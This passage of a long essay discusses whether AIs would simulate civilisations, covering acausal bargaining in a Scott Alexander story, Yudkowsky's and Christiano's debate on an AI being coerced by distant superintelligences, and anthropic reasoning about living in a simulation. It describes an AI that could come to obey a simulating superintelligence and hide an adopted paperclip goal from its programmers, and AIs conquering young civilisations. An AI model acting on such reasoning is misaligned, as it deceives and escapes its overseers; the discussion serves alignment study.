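An AI might also use a simulation to work out an agreement with a rival it has never met. In Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge’s Older Brother*, an AI called 9-tsiak, which awoke more than two billion years ago, reasons that it is almost certainly not the first superintelligence and that an older one would destroy it. It simulates the entity it most fears and threatens to ruin a region of space with its weapons unless it gets fair terms.

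The simulated Older Brother replies that it is frightened too. Like 9-tsiak, it thought when it woke that it was unlikely to be the oldest AI, so it was negotiating its surrender too. The two settle on a rule that stronger AIs will either combine their goals with those of weaker ones or leave them some territory. Older Brother then asks 9-tsiak to spare any civilisation that might one day build a superintelligence, and to hide from it. 9-tsiak objects that beings who do not exist have no leverage. Older Brother answers that, if it exists, it will destroy any AI that has not made this commitment. 9-tsiak agrees, and billions of years later humanity sees no sign of other civilisations.

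The reasoning requires each AI to choose a policy before it knows whether it is the strongest, and then to keep to it. An AI that followed causal decision theory (CDT) would abandon the policy once it found that no stronger AI existed. The simulation must also be accurate enough that what the simulated AI agrees to is good evidence of what a real older AI would do.

Both AIs must also prefer a safe share to a gamble. As a reader of the story noted, an AI that values every paperclip equally would take a 50.001 per cent chance of the whole universe over half of it for certain. An AI whose satisfaction grew with the square root of its territory would prefer the certain half, which would be worth about 71 per cent as much to it as the whole, while an even chance of the whole would be worth only 50 per cent. Avoiding a destructive war would give even the paperclip maximiser some reason to agree.

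Older Brother's last demand is the hardest to defend. Another reader objected that any AI able to consider the demand already exists, so nothing it does can undo its creation, and that the AI may do better to conquer young civilisations before they build competitors. Enforcing the rule could also be dangerous, because an AI that had broken it for a billion years might have a larger army than its enforcers.

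9-tsiak reaches its agreement without simulating any civilisation. It models a typical superintelligence, using nothing but the likelihood that older ones exist.

### The danger of modelling other superintelligences

Yudkowsky thinks we should not let our AIs do what 9-tsiak did unless we are extremely confident that they are aligned and robust. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, which sets out his view, gives four reasons. A simulated superintelligence might escape from the part of the AI that runs it. The AI might decide that it is probably in a simulation itself, and that its true surroundings are whatever the simulator wants them to be. It might give in to blackmail, for example by adopting a paperclip maximiser's goal and hiding this from its programmers. It might also create conscious beings while modelling an alien civilisation, and mistreat them.

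Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* explains the second danger with an AI whose goal is to do what its programmers want. The AI identifies its programmers as whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. A distant superintelligence could simulate a great many AIs that cannot tell themselves apart from this one. The AI would then conclude that the superintelligence probably causes its keystrokes, and would start obeying it. The superintelligence would gain control of everything the AI goes on to own, using only a small amount of computation.

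This works only if the AI reasons about what causes its experiences, has a goal that changes with its beliefs about that cause, and expects distant superintelligences to care what happens here and to act as though their choices determined its model of them. The harm comes from the AI's own model of these superintelligences, so an AI that never thought about them would be safe from this influence. Yudkowsky therefore recommends designing early AIs not to think about aliens at all. He recognises that this would mean suppressing a question that a capable AI would naturally ask when it wondered why the sky looks empty.

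In a reply on Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he was unconcerned about a simulated superintelligence escaping. He argued that speculating about aliens would be a serious problem only if it were a better route to a powerful AI than whatever the developers were already doing. He added that an AI with that much computing power would also be thinking about how to think. The developers would need it to judge its own robustness accurately, a problem they would have to solve anyway. He also worried that raising such strange dangers would lead AI researchers to dismiss more serious ones.

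Yudkowsky answered that he meant a different case, an AI capable of far more than its design allows it to attempt. If such an AI used its spare capacity to think deeply about a hostile mind, it would contain a model of that mind, smaller than the AI itself but without its restraints. He agreed that this was not among the first dangers to explain to sceptics.

Christiano thought it futile to stop sophisticated AIs from considering scenarios that humans can already imagine, and preferred to treat coerced beliefs as a failure of learning. An AI that keeps wrongly predicting that it is in a simulation should learn after the hundredth time that it is not. Yudkowsky replied that the belief might be true. If a superintelligence were running a million copies of an AI, nearly every AI that believed it was in a simulation would be right, and a method that only removed false beliefs would leave the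 original AI open to attack.

An unaligned AI faces this risk too. If other superintelligences can threaten it only once it has modelled them, it has another reason to end each simulation before the simulated civilisation builds a superintelligence.

### Whether the simulator needs civilisations or only AIs

To influence an AI, a simulator has to reproduce the moment of its choice, with the right memories and believable signals from the world around it. Matolcsi's scheme also needs people for the AI to spare, but he would prefer them to be unconscious imitations or actors from outside the simulation. At least some of the simulated AIs must be conscious, because otherwise a conscious AI could infer that it was real and take the Earth without any risk.

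In this scheme, the main reason to simulate whole civilisations is to find out which AIs to influence. Matolcsi suggests sampling the goals of unaligned AIs by simulating how civilisations create them, which is the same survey that a forecaster or a trader would run. A few thousand runs might reveal the common kinds of AI. The simulators could then run as many copies of each AI as they liked, starting shortly before it takes over, without simulating the preceding centuries again.

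If Soares is right about the mismatch, a modest survey would not be enough. The simulators would have to make each history so realistic that the AI in it could find no flaw, which might mean starting from a young planet every time. They would then have a much stronger reason to simulate past civilisations in full, but they might give up the scheme because of the resources required.

Few AIs of the kind that Miller and Turchin describe would have this motive. A paperclip maximiser, for example, has no makers it wants to save in other worlds. It could still offer planets to simulated staple maximisers that agreed to make some paperclips, if it cared about paperclips beyond its reach and did not follow causal decision theory. Those are the conditions for acausal trade, so an AI that met them would already have a reason to carry out the survey.

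## Whether we, or the AI itself, would be inside such a simulation

Whatever reasons an AI has to run past-civilisation simulations, whether we live in one depends on how many people in our position do.

### From running simulations to living in one

Suppose one per cent of civilisations like ours end in an AI that runs 9,900 simulations, the number needed in an earlier example to measure a one per cent share. On average there are 0.01 × 9,900 = 99 simulated civilisations for each real one, and by Bostrom's formula 99 per cent of people in our position live in simulations. If the AI stopped after 20 runs, which were enough to decide whether to build a defence, there would be 0.2 simulated civilisations for each real one, and the figure would be about 17 per cent.

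This inference fails if the simulations contain no conscious people. If 99 runs in 100 use coarse models without conscious people, only about one of the 99 simulated civilisations has anyone conscious in it, and the chance that we are in a simulation falls to about half. Turchin and colleagues point out that if most simulations are like this, being conscious is itself evidence of living in base reality.

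The simulated people must also be in a position like ours. Suppose each of the 99 runs fully models only the 1,000 people whose decisions most affect the AI. The runs then add 99,000 conscious people to a real population of eight billion, so a randomly chosen person is almost certainly real. But each of the 1,000 decision-makers has 99 simulated counterparts, so the head of an AI company would have far more reason than a baker to suspect they are in a forecasting simulation. *Our Reality* gives nearly the opposite advice. It tells Sam Altman and Elon Musk to give its thesis much less credence, because people with such exciting roles are more likely to be in a simulation run for entertainment.

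Finally, each simulated person must count as much as a real one. If a mind's weight depends on the energy its computation uses, as Turchin and colleagues propose, efficient simulations count for less. In their example, each simulation is a million times more efficient than a human brain, but a billion simulations together still outweigh the real person. At that efficiency, with only 99 simulations for each real civilisation, the simulated people would have about one ten-thousandth of the real people's weight.

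All these figures assume that AIs do run such simulations. *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020) objects that calculating a probability from the count alone ignores the hypothesis that nobody runs them. If that hypothesis and the example above are equally likely, the chance that you are in a simulation is half of 99 per cent, or 49.5 per cent. More simulations could not raise it above 50 per cent, unless the number of observers is itself a reason to favour one hypothesis over the other.

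### What our situation is evidence for

*Our Reality* lists many features of our situation that its thesis would explain. A feature supports the thesis only if it is more likely in a forecasting simulation than in base reality or in a simulation with some other purpose.

It is hard to rule out base reality by observation, because a forecaster wants its simulated people to see roughly what real people see at the same stage. More accurate simulations are harder for the people inside them to detect.

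**Living shortly before superintelligent AI.** Living so close to what may be the most important event in history seems odd in base reality, but nearly everyone in a forecasting simulation would do so. It is much less odd in base reality if an unaligned AI is about to destroy humanity, as the thesis supposes, because there will be no vast later population for us to have belonged to. If about 100 billion people have ever lived, the eight billion alive today are eight per cent of them, so living now would favour a simulation of this period over base reality by a factor of about 12. That factor can't be applied on top of the 99 to one above, which already compares people at the same stage.

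Simulators looking for trading partners, or trying to influence young AIs, would choose the same period. The time we live in is better evidence against a suggestion by a reader of *Our Reality* that our simulators want to see how other civilisations do philosophy. Such simulators could learn as much from the eighteenth century, unless they want to know how philosophical views affect which AI a civilisation builds.

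Seeing no aliens may be some evidence that we are in a simulation, because *Our Reality* suggests that a civilisation constrained by aliens would not be worth simulating. But an empty sky is also quite likely in base reality. Before taking the empty sky into account, Sandberg and colleagues gave a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. So even if every simulation had an empty sky, seeing one would multiply the odds that we are in a simulation by at most 2.6. The factor would be smaller still if fast-expanding civilisations exist but their light has not reached us, because the sky in base reality could then look empty even if aliens exist.

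Philosophical simulators might also want an empty sky. When asked why they would not share what they know, the reader suggested that the simulators' own approach might be wrong but too attractive to resist once discovered. Letting other traditions develop independently would protect against this. He added that the simulators might help most civilisations, which would then quickly reach dead ends, and leave a few like ours to explore for longer.

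Evolution would produce suffering in base reality too, so suffering is little evidence that we are in a simulation. It is evidence against simulators who are kind or want to entertain. Miller objected that philosophical simulators would have to be cruel, and the reader replied that much of the world's suffering might not be real. Miller, who lives with chronic pain, answered that he was as sure of his own suffering as of his own consciousness. The reader said he could not rely on this claim, because Miller might be one of the simulation's unconscious people. The reader also suggested that doing philosophy properly might require having suffered.

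If a forecaster mostly simulated uncertain turning points, its simulated people would have a more distinctive history. Another reader inferred that, if we are in such a simulation, important events in our world should be decided by near-even chances more often than unimportant ones. He had joked about this when a bullet narrowly missed Donald Trump. We would not expect this pattern in base reality, so finding it would be evidence that we are simulated. But nobody has measured it, and people remember close calls better when the stakes were high, which could make the pattern seem to exist when it doesn't.

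Physics may be evidence against the thesis. One reader expected a simulator to choose physical laws suited to its purpose, but ours require tracking a vast number of objects. If a simulator can run far more simple worlds than complex ones, we should expect to live in the least detailed world that can support minds without looking obviously fake. Others replied that a simulator could fill in details only where somebody looks. *Our Reality* treats the world's complexity as evidence for the thesis because it suggests an accurate simulation. It also treats the simple mathematics of physics as evidence for the thesis because it saves computation, but acknowledges that this second point weakens the first.

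### The self-indication assumption and Tallinn's tree

The self-indication assumption (SIA), which favours hypotheses that predict more observers like us, can be written as a formula. Let $N$ be the number of observers whose experiences are indistinguishable from yours, and let $X$ be any other feature of the world. SIA multiplies the ordinary probability $P$ of each possibility by the number of such observers it contains, then divides by the expected number so that the probabilities add up to one:

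$$P_{SIA}(N=n,\,X=x) = \frac{n\,P(N=n,\,X=x)}{E[N]}$$

In the earlier example, you gave even odds to a world with no simulations and a world with 99 simulated civilisations for each real one. If people like you are equally common in every civilisation, the second world contains 100 times as many of them. SIA then raises the chance that you are in a simulation from 49.5 to 98 per cent.

In 2012 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong asked whether SIA supports the idea that we live at the last stage of Tallinn's branching tree. Most people in such a tree live at that stage, just before the AI arrives. But we already know what stage of development we have reached, and want to know whether another comes before the AI.

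The table adapts Armstrong's comparison to a tree that splits in two at each stage. It assumes that the number of observers like you is proportional to the number of civilisations at our stage.

| Arrangement | Civilisations at our stage | Civilisations at all stages | Factor by which SIA multiplies its probability, before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree that ends at our stage | 8 | 15 | 8 |
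| Same tree with one more stage after ours | 8 | 31 | 8 |
| Eight separate histories of four stages | 8 | 32 | 8 |
| Smaller tree with one more stage after ours | 4 | 15 | 4 |
| Four separate histories of four stages | 4 | 16 | 4 |

SIA lowers the last two arrangements relative to the others, but gives no reason to prefer the first to the second or third. Once you fix the number of observers like you, the factor of $n$ cancels and SIA has no effect:

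$$P_{SIA}(X=x \mid N=n) = P(X=x \mid N=n)$$

Anyone who favours the first arrangement must therefore have found it more likely to begin with. Armstrong suggests that one could justify this by treating worlds with larger total populations as less likely. That would lower the probability of the second and third arrangements, which hold about twice as many civilisations as the first.

But this would also favour worlds where simulators work out early history statistically and simulate only people close to the AI. SIA would strongly favour a world where a superintelligence did nothing but simulate you over and over. You can avoid these conclusions only if you consider such worlds extremely unlikely from the start.

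The rival self-sampling assumption can count against simulations. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, points out that an advanced civilisation might have many more citizens than simulated people. If such civilisations were common, we should have expected to be citizens of one, so not being citizens is evidence against them. This argument mostly doesn't apply to a paperclip maximiser because it has no citizens, although any conscious minds it uses for its own work might count in the same way.

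We also seem to be too far from superintelligence to be typical of the people in Tallinn's tree. One early critic argued that if the number of simulated people rises exponentially in a maximally efficient tree, we should be a fraction of a second away from superintelligence, rather than years or decades. If the number doubles every year, only about one simulated moment in 1,000 comes ten or more years before superintelligence. If it doubles every month, only about one in 1,000 comes ten or more months before.

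This objection is weaker against a forecaster. Branches from the same beginning tend to resemble each other, so a forecaster has reason to run many separate histories. In a 150-year run with a steady population, 93 per cent of simulated moments come ten or more years before the AI appears.

### Evidence that may itself be simulated

The argument that we are in a simulation seems to undermine itself, because our evidence that an AI could run so many simulations comes from physics and computer science. If we are in a simulation, that evidence describes the simulated world, and the simulator's computers might be nothing like ours.

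Turchin and colleagues reply that this objection already assumes we are in a simulation. They accept that it casts doubt on our guesses about the simulators' computers and ethics. Their reply is inadequate, because a critic can suppose that we are in a simulation merely to show that the argument would then lose its support.

Carlsmith distinguishes this problem from a second one, which he calls selective scepticism. Bostrom's simulators save computation by faking the stars, so anyone who accepts Bostrom's argument must doubt that the stars are real while trusting our estimates of what a planet-sized computer could do. The evidence for the stars is at least as good as the evidence for those estimates.

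Carlsmith avoids both problems by dropping the premise about computing power. His version only restricts which beliefs we can hold together. Suppose a world contains $R$ simulated people for each real one, among people broadly like you, and nothing in your experience makes it more likely that you are real. Then only $1/(R+1)$ of your credence in that world can go to being real in it. If you give 20 per cent credence to a world where $R$ is 99, you must give 19.8 per cent to being simulated in that world and 0.2 per cent to being real in it.

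To show why this is plausible, Carlsmith imagines a scientist in a white room, about to press a button that will create a billion simulated people with exactly her experiences. According to a sign, the button does nothing if she is already in a simulation. It would be strange for her to feel sure that she is the real one. Carlsmith thinks it would make little difference if the copies saw slightly different random specks of light.

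A forecasting AI would mostly simulate species other than ours, so it matters whether those simulations bear on whether we are simulated. Carlsmith considers a government that announces it will simulate a billion civilisations of squid people and no humans. You have hands, so you are not one of the simulated squid people. But you could be a human simulated by lions, in a world where the human government makes the same announcement but never runs the simulations. His best guess is that the restriction applies here too, though he finds it hard to say how far it extends.

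The restriction does not determine how likely we are to be in a simulation. Carlsmith starts with someone who is sure they are real but thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that most people like us are simulated. He then describes several ways to make these beliefs consistent.

| Response | Credence in being simulated | Credence that most people like us are simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the 20 per cent | 20% | 20% |
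| Decide that simulations must be rare | about 0% | about 0% |
| Allow that our evidence about computing may be false | about 36% | about 16% |
| Keep the 20 per cent on the assumption that one is real | about 100% | about 100% |

The second response resembles the scientist's conclusion that her button must be broken. The last comes from an argument by Teruji Thomas. Suppose you think that, if you are real, there is a one per cent chance that simulated people outnumber real ones by a billion to one. Then you must be a billion times as likely to be simulated in such a world as to be real in it, and so ten million times as likely to be simulated in such a world as to be real at all. Carlsmith replies that you can lower your one per cent estimate instead.

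If an AI simulated civilisations to forecast how others behave, the problem of false evidence would be less serious, because the AI would copy its own physics and computing. An AI surveying trading partners across a multiverse might simulate many kinds of physics, so our evidence would be a poorer guide to its world.

### What the simulator should conclude about itself

Greene argues in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that anyone about to run ancestor-simulations should conclude that they are already in one, because their decision is strong evidence that civilisations survive long enough to run simulations and choose to do so.

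Whether we or the AI would be inside such a simulation depends on how long simulators let their runs continue. A forecaster would probably stop most runs when the AI's makers lost control of it. An AI that has taken over and is planning simulations has passed that point, so it can't be in one of the runs that stop there.

Suppose each simulator lets 30 extra runs continue so that it can check its predictions, and one per cent of them produce an AI that runs simulations. There are then 0.3 simulated AIs of this kind for each real one, so the AI should be only about 23 per cent confident that it is in such a simulation, even though its makers should have been 99 per cent confident that they were in one.

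Greene is mainly concerned that simulators may terminate any run whose inhabitants start simulations of their own, because these would need extra computation. Programmers usually end a program that uses too many resources. The simulators could instead make the inhabitants' computers fail, or make the inhabitants lose interest in building them, but a simulation altered in this way would be less useful for research.

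Greene illustrates the danger with a hypothetical computer scientist, Margaret, who can run millions of simulations of her own past. Her program terminates any simulated Margaret who chooses to run it and lets the others live out their lives, but no Margaret, real or simulated, can tell which she is.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), Margaret should not run the program unless she values the results more than her life. Running it would be evidence that the real Margaret runs it too, and therefore that she herself is almost certainly a simulation about to die. Refusing would be evidence that the simulations don't exist.

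Causal decision theory (CDT) gives no stable answer. Her choice can't change whether she is simulated, but running the program can get her terminated if she is. Suppose seeing the results would be worth one unit to her and losing her life would be as bad as losing nine. Running the program is then worthwhile only if she thinks the chance that she is simulated is below 10 per cent. If she leans towards running it, she should expect that the real Margaret did too. She should then think it more likely that she is simulated, which makes running it look worse. If she leans against running it, she should think it less likely that she is simulated, which makes running it look better.

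An updateless Margaret would compare what happens if every Margaret runs the program with what happens if none does. If they all run it, the real one sees the results and millions of simulated ones die early, but without the program the simulated ones would never have lived. Her choice depends on how she values those short lives.

A paperclip maximiser has much less reason to hesitate to run simulations under any of these theories. It doesn't value its own survival for its own sake. Running the simulations could help it make more paperclips if it is real, and if it is simulated, it has no real steel, so termination wouldn't reduce the number of real paperclips. The risk of termination would matter to an AI that counted simulated paperclips or wanted to survive. It would also matter if the simulators might otherwise have given the AI real planets, as in Matolcsi's scheme.

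EDT also gives civilisations like ours an odd reason to forbid such simulations, because our refusal would be evidence that civilisations like ours usually refuse. The effect might be small. If our refusal were evidence that half of the AIs in the original example would run no simulations, the number of simulated civilisations for each real one would fall from 99 to 49.5, and the chance that we are in a simulation would fall only from 99 to 98 per cent. CDT gives us no such reason, since nothing we do now can change whether we are in a simulation.

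As with Matolcsi's offer, though, CDT can recommend cooperation to an agent that may be simulated. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers Newcomb's problem with a predictor that simulates the player. A simulated player who takes one box causes the predictor to put $1 million in it. If the player thinks it equally likely that she is real or simulated, taking one box gains an average of $499,500 over taking both.

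This assumes that the simulated player wants the real one to be rich. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) asks what she would want, given that she will presumably cease to exist soon after choosing. People in a forecasting simulation could likewise influence what the simulator does in base reality, but might not live to benefit from it.

### Whether it is dangerous to find out

Greene also warns against physics experiments designed to test whether we live in a simulation. If we discovered that we do, our history might no longer resemble the one the simulators wanted to study, and they might end the simulation.

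Turchin and colleagues describe two such tests. One looked for signs of a grid underlying space in the scattering of cosmic rays. The other counted radiation-induced errors in computer memory, in case radiation striking the simulator's machines was causing them. The errors became rarer when the computer was moved underground, so radiation in our own world was causing them.

Greene's critics reply that a faulty experiment could convince a real civilisation that it was simulated, and that simulators might want to know what would happen next. Discovering that we are simulated might also change less than Greene fears, since people would still have to deal with wars and pandemics, and many already believe that a god created the world. The simulators might suspect that they are simulated themselves, which would make our discovery especially interesting to them.

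Suspecting that we are in a simulation is less dangerous than proving it, because an accurate simulation has to include that suspicion, as *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) also argues. To an AI that simulates us to make predictions, even proof would matter only if it changed which AI we built.

### Whether the belief should change how we act

A reader of *Our Reality* argued that it makes almost no practical difference whether we are in a simulation, because a useful simulation would have the same physics as base reality and he would act much the same either way. Another reader argued that anyone who simulates us does so because our decisions resemble decisions that affect enormous resources, and that we should therefore act as if our decisions had those effects.

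A third reader reached a similar conclusion from the updateless view. If one world contains many instances of your mind, they shape that world together. On this view, you should ask what their shared decision does instead of trying to work out which instance you are.

But a shared decision can have different effects in a simulation that will soon end. Suppose you can help ten people now or 500 people several centuries from now. If you are certainly real, the second option helps more people. If you have 99 simulated counterparts who choose as you do, and their worlds will end within decades, helping people now benefits 1,000 people, while helping people later still benefits only 500. Carlsmith notes that some writers have argued on similar grounds for caring less about the distant future or acting more selfishly.

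The case for preventing an AI disaster is less sensitive to this argument, because saving eight billion people in the one real world would still do more good than helping ten million people in each of 100 worlds.

One participant in the discussion thought the belief could matter in other ways. If the simulators sample species that might have existed, we may have no real counterparts for our decisions to help. Escaping the simulation or negotiating with its owners might then do more good than acting as though we were real. He also thought people in a simulation should care what its owners conclude from watching them, but did not know what conclusion to hope for.

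He and another reader also thought pausing AI development could be useful, because the simulator would have to wait for its result. But the pause would have to be temporary, since deciding never to build a superintelligent AI would probably end the simulation too.
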